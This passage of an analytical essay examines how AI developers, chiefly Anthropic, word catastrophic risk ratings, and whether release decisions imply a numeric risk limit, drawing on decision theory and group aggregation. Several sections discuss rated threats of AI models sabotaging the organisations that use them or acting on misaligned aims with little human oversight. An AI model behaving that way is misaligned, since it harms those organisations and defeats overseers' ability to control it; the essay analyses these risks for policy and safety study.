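These scores should be discounted somewhat. The criteria come from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the assessment, and a company that thinks explicit tolerances are premature will score badly on those criteria. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company copying the best of its peers on every criterion would score 75% on governance and only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the part that includes risk tolerance.

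The assessment covers what companies promised, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to showing how a company judges risk when it goes ahead.

### Four ratings and a verdict

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the policy that dropped the language implying a pause. It covers all the company's models, including those Anthropic runs only internally. It rates four catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means the most severe ones, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

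| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI models sabotaging the organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
| Chemical or biological weapons of known types | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

For each threat, Anthropic considers the risk its models add to the risk from other developers. It also considers what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second risk could be several times the first, but the summary has one rating for both.

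Anthropic then concluded that its AI development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", reasoning that they kept the company in a position to do things that might benefit the world, such as putting AI to especially beneficial uses and informing the public about the technology. This is a strong claim, because a societal test has to count the losses to everybody, and Jones doubts that AI companies do this.

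Anthropic openly says that it chose to go ahead, that some risk remained, and that it thinks the benefits were worth it. But the summary doesn't give the probability of any of the four catastrophes, or how probable one would have to be for the test to fail.

Anthropic does use numbers for other things. In February it said it was prioritising forms of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by 50% or more. This is a proportional increase, from 10% to 15% or from 0.1% to 0.15%, but Anthropic didn't state the starting probability.

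The August edition contains more figures, some of which the AI blogger thezvi quotes or summarises in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's best internal model could diagnose 62.8% of a set of past research problems, while the company would expect roughly 85% from a model able to replace its research staff. In the most acute version of the threat from automated AI research, progress within a year would be equivalent to scaling up AI by a factor of between a thousand and 10 billion.

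A company that can publish a range that wide could presumably publish a wide range of probabilities too. Anthropic explains that the probabilities for this threat are difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". Words are convenient when people disagree in this way, because colleagues who put a risk at 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000 can still agree to call it low.

### From "very low" to "low"

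Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment, roughly the risk that its models act on aims they shouldn't have, four times in ten months. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, as a trial. Anthropic published the third in an update that accompanied a new model, Mythos Preview.

| Date | Models | Rating of misalignment risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
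| October 2025 | Those deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In its April rating, Anthropic kept the phrase "very low" even though it thought the risk had risen, so the phrase covers a range of risk levels. The company added that it would have to make faster progress on mitigations to keep risks low.

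In August, Anthropic changed the word it used to rate risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, and that it was not slowing development broadly.

It isn't clear that Anthropic's best estimate of the risk went up when it changed its rating from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, the company wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and that it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. A company might make the same change because its estimate rose from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, or because it no longer trusted an estimate that was still 1 in 2,000.

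By carrying on, Anthropic showed that it will accept a risk it calls low, as it had already done in February with a "low" rating for novel weapons. To find the limit, an observer needs a case in which Anthropic stopped because of the risk. Model 2 doesn't appear to be one. It was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and Anthropic had no plans to release it, but the company told Axios that it was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them.

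In August, Anthropic also corrected its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, from "very low" to "low". The same part of the report covers a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which is described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves some credit for making the correction in public. The February verdict required only that the risks be "low", so the correction doesn't change it, but whether it should change depends on the probabilities.

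### Which probabilities could "low" cover?

Suppose society considers a catastrophe 999 times as bad as the benefits of Anthropic's work are good. If the benefits are worth 1 unit and the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of going ahead is 1 − 1,000p, so the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000.

| If "low" means | Expected value of going ahead | Cost-benefit test |
| --- | --- | --- |
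| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | Passes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | Breaks even |
| 1 in 100 | −9 | Fails |
| 1 in 20 | −49 | Fails |

Someone might call any of these probabilities low. A surgeon could call a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a major operation low, but few passengers would board an airplane with the same chance of dying.

The verdict also depends on the assumed ratio of harm to benefit. If a catastrophe is only nine times as bad as the benefits are good, the break-even probability is 10% and every row passes. If it is 99,999 times as bad, the first row just breaks even and the others fail. So a reader who accepts all of Anthropic's ratings still has to guess both the probability and the ratio to check its conclusion, whereas if Anthropic published the probability, the reader would have to guess only the ratio.

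Rating the threats separately can also hide an unacceptable total risk. If the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000, a threat with a probability of 1 in 2,000 passes, but four such threats could together carry a risk of nearly 1 in 500, which fails.

In August, Anthropic broke down the risk from each kind of misalignment into the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nothing prevents. These three terms could be stated as numbers and multiplied to give the risk, but the contents list of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses phrases. For example, it lists unknown, severe misalignment across a broad range of situations as "very unlikely", and the harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If the phrase for each term covers a tenfold range, their product covers a thousandfold range, such as from 1 in 100,000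 to 1 in 100.

Words can be exact if somebody defines them. The FAA's guidance, for example, ties "extremely improbable" to one in a billion per flight-hour. Thezvi doesn't think any strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium" in Anthropic's case, and leans towards "medium" for misalignment. Thezvi may consider a catastrophe more likely than Anthropic does, or the two may use the words differently, and readers can't tell which from the ratings.

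### What a bare number would leave out

If Anthropic had published only a number, such as "1 in 1,000", the public would know much less about why it thought the risk was low and couldn't have judged its reasoning. The August report is 186 pages long. Thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it didn't have to. Thezvi also found the arguments for a low risk weaker than expected, and became slightly less confident that the risk was low.

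The reports also describe what would increase the risk. In February, Anthropic said that catastrophic sabotage would be "highly plausible" if AI models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little human oversight, though this would depend partly on whether the models had dangerous goals. Readers can watch for those conditions without knowing any probability.

Outside reviewers can use the reasoning too. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published two versions of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February section on automated research. In the second version, METR took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, but still did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its "very low" rating. The risk may still have been very low, but METR could find the weakness in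 the argument only because Anthropic had given one.

METR was more favorable about the August ratings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not redact any of it, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

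For automated research, METR had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. The two findings are compatible because the threshold concerns how fast AI is advancing, while the rating concerns how likely a catastrophe is.

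The public saw little of the evidence behind this agreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk. Readers therefore learned how Anthropic rated this threat in words, and that METR agreed. They can't tell whether METR and Anthropic had similar probabilities in mind, since one could have meant 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000. Stating probabilities would have settled that, and would probably have given rivals very little to copy.

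Readers learn something when a company changes the word it uses for a risk. The Next Web notes that most of the coverage of the August report led on the move from "very low" to "low", so the public did learn that Anthropic had become more worried. But the word changes only when the risk changes enough to need a different one. In April the risk rose but the word stayed the same, and Anthropic had to add a clause to say that the risk had risen.

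### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

According to Axios, when Anthropic published its August report, OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This is closer to a refusal than Anthropic's decision about Model 2. But OpenAI was trying to rule out an ability, which is only a proxy for risk, and no test can do that with certainty. In practice, "rule out" has to mean showing that the ability is improbable enough. OpenAI's general criterion for going ahead, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, raises the same question of how much is enough.

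Google DeepMind dropped its "2x" figure for automated AI research, while Anthropic's threshold is now an explicit doubling. Anthropic's version is easier to check, but it is still a capability threshold, not a risk limit.

Thezvi takes such thresholds seriously but no longer literally. Thezvi would expect a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and probably to treat a model that seemed obviously dangerous as having crossed the threshold even if it had not. On this view, the companies' real limits depend on their judgment of each case, and the published thresholds only approximate those limits.

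Governments have begun to attach legal consequences to the companies' wording. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, and a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

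It is legally unclear what would violate a promise to keep risk "acceptable", because the company could say that it judged the risk acceptable when it went ahead. If it had instead promised to keep the chance of mass death below 1 in 10,000 a year, a regulator could ask to see its estimate and dispute it.

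## Whether a decision must imply a single probability

In August 2026 Anthropic kept developing AI while acknowledging that it had no consensus on how likely automated research was to lead to catastrophe. If the people in charge disagree, or have no figure in mind, the company may have no number to hide. Defenders of the implicit risk tolerance argument can answer that the company still had to choose, and that people whose choices are consistent commit themselves to a probability even if they never work it out. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched this idea in 1926, and the American statistician Leonard Savage published a full theorem in 1954.

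### How choices can reveal a probability

Suppose a company director ranks a successful release first, holding the model back second, and a release that leads to a deadly accident last. Let the success have a value of 1 and the accident a value of 0. The director considers lotteries between the two, with known chances, until one seems exactly as good as holding back. If that lottery has a 99% chance of success, holding back has a value of 0.99. Compared with holding back, the accident is 99 times as bad as the success is good, so the break-even probability of an accident is 1%.

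The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits Ramsey with this way of measuring how strongly somebody prefers one outcome to another. The same method works for beliefs. Nobody knows the chance that the real release will cause an accident, but if the director considers the release exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.5% chance of the accident, the director's credence in an accident is 0.5%. The director has now revealed both an estimate (0.5%) and a limit (1%).

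Using lotteries with known chances means assuming some probabilities from the start. Ramsey avoided this by looking for an event that the person doesn't care about in itself and would be equally happy to bet on or against for the same prize. Their credence in that event must be one half, so bets on it can serve as the first lotteries.

Savage started with beliefs. If the director can choose whether a prize pays out when the accident happens or when a coin lands heads ten times in a row, the choice shows which event the director considers more likely. If the director prefers the accident to ten heads, but prefers nine heads to the accident, the director's credence in the accident lies between 1 in 1,024 and 1 in 512. Bets on combinations of longer sequences of flips can narrow that range indefinitely.

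Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey six axioms, there is exactly one probability function that, together with a scale of value, represents all of those preferences as maximising expected value. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. Philosophers call results of this kind representation theorems.

### What the axioms demand

Savage's theorem is about preferences between *acts*. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and the person choosing cannot control which state is the real one.

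| Axiom | In plain words |
| --- | --- |
| Ordering | The person can rank any two acts, and the rankings never go in a circle |
| Sure-thing principle | States in which two acts have the same outcome don't affect which act is better |
| State neutrality | The ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on the state in which they occur |
| Neutrality about prizes | Changing the prize doesn't change which event the person would rather stake it on |
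| Some preference | The person isn't indifferent between everything |
| Fine division | The states divide so finely that attaching a terrible outcome to one small piece never reverses a preference |

These axioms cover many comparisons. With only three states (the model is harmless, it causes an accident, or it causes mass death) and four outcomes, there are 4³ = 64 acts and 2,016 pairs of acts to compare. A company that releases a model has chosen between the acts in one pair. The full theorem needs infinitely many states.

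A single decision can't conflict with expected utility theory, because every option maximises expected utility for some pair of probability and utility functions, as Meacham and Weisberg (2011) note in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*.

A defender can say that the other 2,015 preferences exist, though unobserved, because the company *would* choose one way or the other if it had to. This defense depends on completeness, the first half of the ordering axiom, which requires that for any two options, the person considers one at least as good as the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, completeness holds automatically if a preference is just a disposition to choose, since a person who must choose will choose something. But most philosophers think a preference is a judgment that explains the choice, and people can lack such a judgment.

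Suppose a director can't say whether releasing a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death is better or worse than holding it back. If the two options were exactly tied, any improvement would break the tie, so the director should prefer to release the model if the chance were 1 in 1,100. Many people would still be unable to say which was better. Their ranking of the options is incomplete, and if someone forces them to choose, the choice may depend on something arbitrary, such as who spoke last at the meeting.

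Most decision theorists accept a weaker requirement, proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that it should be possible to fill the gaps in a set of preferences without breaking the other axioms. A board with no view about risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 meets this requirement, because it could fill the gap with a limit of, say, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50,000. Jeffrey's requirement ensures that at least one number fits the board's preferences, but premise 4 of the implicit risk tolerance argument needs exactly one.

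### Money pumps and sure losses

The usual defence of the axioms is that people who violate them can lose money for nothing. Suppose a company prefers a partial release to a full one, a delay to a partial release, and a full release to a delay. It would pay a small fee to swap the full release for the partial one, another to swap that for the delay, and a third to get back to the full release. This cycle, called a money pump, leaves the company where it began but three fees poorer, and it can be repeated.

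There is a similar argument that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a director thinks $2 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if a model contributes to a fatal accident next year, and $97 is fair for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. Someone can buy both tickets from the director for $99. Exactly one will pay out, so the director loses $1 whatever happens. To avoid this, the two prices must add up to $100, just as the probabilities must add up to 1.

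These arguments make a good case that circular preferences and mismatched prices are mistakes, but a much weaker case that everybody needs a precise probability. A director could agree to buy the accident ticket at $1 or less and to sell it at $4 or more, but decline to trade at prices in between. Nobody can guarantee a profit against those two prices, which correspond to the lower and upper probabilities of an imprecise credence.

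A money pump can exploit someone with incomplete preferences, but only if they are careless. Suppose a board prefers six months of testing to five, and can't rank an immediate release against either. Its preferences permit it to swap the six-month plan for an immediate release, and then to swap the immediate release for five months of testing, which it considers worse than the plan it started with. The board can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing to settle for anything worse. That is harder when its members change, which is a good reason to write down what it has decided.

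Some critics also object to using money at all, because it seems odd to call a belief unreasonable just because holding it is expensive. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that credences should obey the probability laws because they will otherwise be further from the truth than they need to be. But Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that Joyce's argument doesn't connect credences to what anyone does. If credences come before decisions and are justified independently of them, then whether a board has a precise credence depends on its members' opinions, and its decision to release a model does very little to settle whether it has one.

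The biggest limitation of the coherence arguments is that they are about how people *ought* to be, whereas the implicit risk tolerance argument is that companies already have a limit and are keeping it quiet. A company that ought to have a limit may not have one, just as a company that ought to have kept accounts may have none. Ramsey seems to have moved towards the "ought" reading. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced his earlier psychological account of probability with one that treats it as a consistency condition for people who maximise expected utility. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* blames some of the later confusion on decision theorists who didn't separate measuring people's beliefs from justifying claims about what rational beliefs are like.

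### "As if"

Even perfectly coherent choices would show only that a person acts *as if* they had a certain probability. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, which doesn't mean there is a teller inside. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences and acts on them. Applying Savage's theorem to those preferences would still attribute to Holmes his old beliefs, which he no longer holds.

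Lyle Zynda raised a related problem in 2000. The theorem says that only one *probability* function fits a person's preferences, but functions that aren't probabilities can fit them too when combined with a different rule for choosing. Meacham and Weisberg give an example. Take the person's probability p for each event and replace it with

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2.

An even chance then becomes 0, a chance of 1% becomes about −0.99, and certainty becomes infinite. A little algebra turns the break-even rule, p < B/(B + L), into

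(f + 1) × L < B.

A developer with a "degree of belief" of −0.99 who followed this rule would make exactly the same decisions as one with a credence of 1% who maximised expected value, so their decisions alone can't show which of the two views a developer holds.

One answer is that the two representations describe the same developer on different scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Zynda proposed that only the ordering is real, so it makes sense to say that someone considers an accident more likely than a war, but not how much more likely. If that were right, a numeric risk limit would be an artefact of the scale. Meacham and Weisberg think Zynda gives up too much, because to explain what people do, we need facts about *how much* more likely they think one thing is than another. More recently, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* has proposed an account of when two representations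 mean the same thing.

The scale problem alone probably weakens the case for numeric limits only slightly. A director who thinks an accident is exactly as likely as drawing the one black ball from an urn of 1,000 has made a definite judgment, which everyone can agree to call 1 in 1,000. The Holmes problem is more serious because it remains even after we agree on a scale. A board can act as if it had a credence of 1 in 1,000 even if nobody on it has thought about the probability.

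### Extinction and state-dependent utility

Savage's method assumes that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. Suppose a trader is sure that the yen will end the year at either 100 or 150 to the dollar, and would be equally happy to win a dollar in either case. That suggests a credence of 50% in each. But 100 yen will be worth a dollar at the first rate and 67 cents at the second, so the trader will value a bet that pays 100 yen at the first rate one and a half times as much as a bet that pays 100 yen at the second. Someone who assumed that a yen always has the same value would infer credences of 60% and 40%, even though the trader's opinions are the same.

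When the worth of outcomes depends on the state, even a complete record of someone's choices can't pin down their credence. Only the product of probability and value affects each choice, so an observer can raise one and lower the other. These two developers, for instance, would make the same decisions:

| | Chance of catastrophe | Value of catastrophe | Value of success | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
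| First developer | 1% | −50 | 1 | 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 |
| Second developer | 10% | −5 | 1.1 | 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 |

The same rescaling works for every act that either developer could consider. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined this problem in 1990. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler developed axioms within Savage's framework for people who value outcomes differently depending on which event occurs. They found that the probabilities are then no longer unique, and offered an economic reason for selecting one set over the others.

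The assumption that prizes keep their value is often close enough to true for everyday risks, but it fails for human extinction because nobody would be left to collect the prize. In Savage's system, someone who doesn't care which prize they get if an event occurs treats that event as certain not to occur. An observer who followed the method strictly would therefore conclude that the director considers extinction impossible, even if the director is terrified of it.

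Savage's solution was to describe outcomes in more detail, so that the prize becomes "a million dollars, and humanity is alive to spend it". But the theorem requires preferences over every combination of states and outcomes, so the director would have to rank an act that leaves humanity alive in the state where humanity is extinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an internal tension in Savage's framework, since more detailed outcomes produce more acts that make no sense.

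A director who survived an attack that killed 100,000 people could still collect a bet and spend the money, so the director's bets beforehand would give at least a rough idea of their credence in such an attack. Bets on human extinction would reveal less, because nobody could collect them. Loss of human control is somewhere in between, because it is hard to say what money would be worth afterwards. The argument that choices reveal a probability is therefore weakest for extinction, the outcome that worries people most.

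### People who don't maximise expected value

Suppose you can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. People tend to take the certain $2,400. Now suppose you can have a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. People tend to choose the 33% chance. The French economist Maurice Allais noticed that no utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has a value of zero, the first choice implies that

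0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500),

and the second implies the reverse.

Many people place a special value on certainty, even when the probabilities are known. A developer who does so might refuse to raise the risk of extinction from zero to 0.5% but agree to raise it from 10% to 10.5%. An expected-value maximiser would be slightly *more* willing to add the half point when the starting risk was zero. Anyone who inferred the developer's limit from one situation and applied it to the other would get the wrong answer.

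The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that such preferences can be rational. In Buchak's theory, a person has ordinary credences and values as well as a risk function, r, which determines how much weight a chance of something better gets. Going ahead is then better than holding back if

r(1 − p) × (B + L) > L.

If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as success is good, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 1% under the ordinary formula, where r(x) = x, and about 0.5% with r(x) = x², a standard way to represent caution. So two developers with the same credences and values can have limits that differ by a factor of two, and a developer's decision to go ahead doesn't show which limit that developer has.

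Others refuse to trade catastrophe against benefits. One version of the precautionary principle ranks options by the chance of catastrophe and considers benefits only to break ties. A developer who followed it could still release a model if it believed that its careful approach would lower the total risk from 10% to 9.5%. We could not infer from the release how the developer weighs extinction against profit, because it makes no such comparison. The economist and philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson argues that this kind of theory is hypersensitive to trivial differences. A developer who followed it literally would have to give up a cure for cancer to cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion.

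People also often decide without a formula. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although we would save $10 either way. They conclude from the psychological evidence that people decide through a complex mixture of methods and shortcuts. Companies use shortcuts too. A board might release any model that passes the same tests as the last one and draws no objection from the security team. This is satisficing, or taking an option that is good enough without looking for the best. Capability thresholds work in much the same way.

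A defender can reply that somebody chose the rule. Presumably the board would change its tests if it learned that they passed one in every ten catastrophic models, but wouldn't bother if they passed one in a billion. This shows that rule-followers have some limit in a loose sense. But the argument still depends on completeness, because the board may have no opinion about the wide range between those two rates.

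### Two directors and one vote

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the decision-maker is one person, or a board that thinks like one. Real decisions about frontier models involve several people, and their agreement on what to do can hide disagreement about everything else.

Suppose a company has two directors. Director A thinks a release has a 0.1% chance of causing mass death, which A considers 500 times as bad as success is good. Director B puts the chance at 5%, but considers mass death only 10 times as bad. Both vote for the release.

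| | Credence | L as a multiple of B | Break-even probability | Expected value (success = 1) | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | 0.1% | 500 | 0.2% | +0.50 | Go ahead |
| Director B | 5% | 10 | 9.1% | +0.45 | Go ahead |
| Averages | 2.55% | 255 | 0.4% | −5.5 | Hold back |

If we assign the company the average credence and average values of its directors, its unanimous decision was a terrible one by its own standards. The expected loss is 0.5 for each director but 6.5 (2.55% of 255) for the company. Nearly all of the company's figure comes from combining B's high credence with A's high ratio, a combination neither director holds.

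The averages also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. The table counts success as 1 for both directors. If we instead count mass death as −1 for both, success is worth 1/500 to A and 1/10 to B. The average value of success is then 0.051, the break-even probability rises to about 4.9%, and the averaged board goes ahead. The directors' preferences don't determine which units to use, because a person's utility scale measures only how their own outcomes compare with one another.

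Economists have shown that the difficulty extends beyond averaging. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered any procedure that forms the group's beliefs from the members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone. They required it to adopt any belief that everyone shares, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that the group's beliefs must then always be those of one particular member, a dictator. Mongin (1995) reached similar conclusions about dictatorship from Savage's axioms and fairly weak requirements to respect unanimity.

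If the company adopted all of director A's views, it would never overrule a unanimous vote. But its risk limit would then be director A's, and director B's would have no effect.

We can avoid this problem if we drop the demand that the group always follow a unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler found that a suitably restricted version of that demand leads to averaging both beliefs and values. The restriction makes sense here because A and B agree only by accident, which economists call spurious unanimity. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) requires the group to revise its beliefs properly as evidence arrives, as well as to maximise expected utility. The group must then average its members' values in the usual way but combine their beliefs geometrically, by multiplying probabilities and taking roots. With equal weights, the two directors' combined credence is about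 0.7% instead of 2.55%. That is still above the 0.4% break-even probability in the table, so this method would also overrule the vote.

The board's implied credence could therefore be 0.1%, 0.7%, 2.55% or 5%, depending on whose views count and how we combine them. The vote gives no reason to prefer any of these figures.

A board can also violate the axioms when none of its members does. Suppose three directors rank a full release, a delay and scrapping the model. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers a delay, then scrapping, then release, and the third prefers scrapping, then release, then a delay. Two out of three prefer release to delay, two prefer delay to scrapping, and two prefer scrapping to release. The majority's preferences form a cycle, which no combination of a probability and a set of values could represent. The final decision may depend on which vote the chair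 calls first.

### What numbers would justify the decision?

Outsiders can ask what the probability of harm would have to be for a company's decision to be a good one, without showing that the company has a hidden number. If extinction is 1,000 times as bad as the benefits of a release are good, going ahead has a positive expected value only if it adds less than about a 0.1% chance of extinction. This threshold is the same however the directors made their decision.

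The company can then answer that it believes the risk is below 0.1% and explain why. It can argue that the benefits are larger or that extinction isn't 1,000 times as bad. It can also reject expected value and defend another way of deciding, but most of the alternatives wouldn't justify larger risks. Buchak's cautious developer has a lower limit than the ordinary formula gives, and the strict precautionary principle would forbid any added risk of catastrophe. A company that simply followed its usual rule can explain why it trusts the rule.

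This weaker claim supports demanding that companies give reasons for their decisions, and it lets outsiders catch some contradictions. For example, if a company says that a release adds a 1% risk of extinction and that extinction would be at least 1,000 times as bad as the benefits are good, it can't defend the release as maximising expected value, whatever else it believes.

The implicit risk tolerance argument doesn't support the accusation that a company with no stated limit must be hiding one. The company might truthfully answer that its directors never settled on a limit and would disagree if they tried. That would be an odd defence for a decision that could kill a great many people, but the complaint would then be that nobody had thought the limit through. Publishing existing documents wouldn't fix that, because someone would still have to choose a limit for the first time.

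Asking for numbers could also change the decision. If the two directors showed each other their figures and settled on a shared credence of 2.55%, B would still vote to go ahead, since that is well below B's break-even probability of 9.1%. A would vote to hold back, because A's break-even probability is 0.2%.

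## Imprecise credences and the limits they allow

Suppose the two directors still can't agree on a credence after a day of argument. The board can then honestly say only that the probability of mass death is "somewhere between 0.1% and 5%". Many philosophers and statisticians believe that one careful person can also reasonably hold a range of probabilities without favouring any of them. A company in this position has no single risk estimate to compare with a limit, so its decision to go ahead is harder to interpret.

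### A set of probabilities

An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities that together represent one state of belief. The lowest and highest values in the set are called the lower and upper probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The person believes whatever all the members agree on. Someone whose credence in a catastrophe runs from 0.1% to 5% thinks it less likely than drawing an ace from a deck of cards (about 7.7%), but has no view on whether it is more or less likely than drawing the only black ball from an urn of 100 (1%).

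The American economist Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known case for such sets in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But many of the same people would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. No single probability of blue fits both preferences.

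A set of probabilities can fit them. The chance of red is exactly one third, while the chance of blue could be anything from zero to two thirds.

| The bet wins if the marble is | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| Not red | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Not blue | 1/3 | 1 |

Someone who judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning will prefer red to blue and "not red" to "not blue". Some experiments suggest that fewer people choose this way than researchers once thought. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have a different explanation for these choices. They think people suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the odds, which would be a sensible suspicion in most of life.

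In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi warns against confusing a credence that nobody has measured accurately with one that isn't definite. He used "imprecise" only for bad measurement, but most later writers use it for both. Patient questioning could reveal a hidden number if a board has a definite credence that it has never worked out, but not if its credence is indefinite, because then there is no such number.

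### Why AI catastrophe is a candidate

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI to a sceptic. An insurer can base a driver's risk on the past accidents of similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to AI extinction. People have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but these provide little evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

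A good theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and governance, for which there is no comparable theory, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how widely such judgments vary by citing a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and spent months trying to persuade one another.

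| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds. If the break-even probability for some decision about AI were 1%, the typical AI expert would hold back and the typical forecasting expert would go ahead.

Track records can't settle who is right. A forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1% would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that distinguishing this forecaster from one who always gives the true probability would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method, and around a trillion with another. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who think AI is extremely powerful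 are more likely to work on it.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that putting probabilities on such events is useful and can inform policy. (Hickman worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus.)

A reader who commented on the original essay made a more awkward objection. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, but the reader argued that nobody can be confident of that without knowing how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, while the reader wanted the policies to help if the risk were high, too.

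Companies can't rely much on the essay. It limits its claim to public policy and accepts that forecasts may help private decision-makers. It also puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom because of a speculative risk. A company that releases a frontier model imposes a speculative risk on others, so a similar principle might put the burden on the company.

The tournament is old by AI standards, but the disagreement has continued since. Hubinger's figure of over 10% and Hinton's remark about wild guesses both date from 2026.

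### Joyce on the weight of evidence

Disagreement between people doesn't prove that any of them should have an imprecise credence, since each could hold a precise one and think the others mistaken. The philosopher James Joyce argues for imprecise credences from the evidence a person has. Suppose you have watched one coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses and have never seen a second coin tossed. With precise credences, you would probably give each a 50% chance of heads. Joyce thinks these are different states of belief, because you have a lot of evidence for one and none for the other. He would represent your credence as exactly 50% for the familiar coin and as a wide range for the unfamiliar one.

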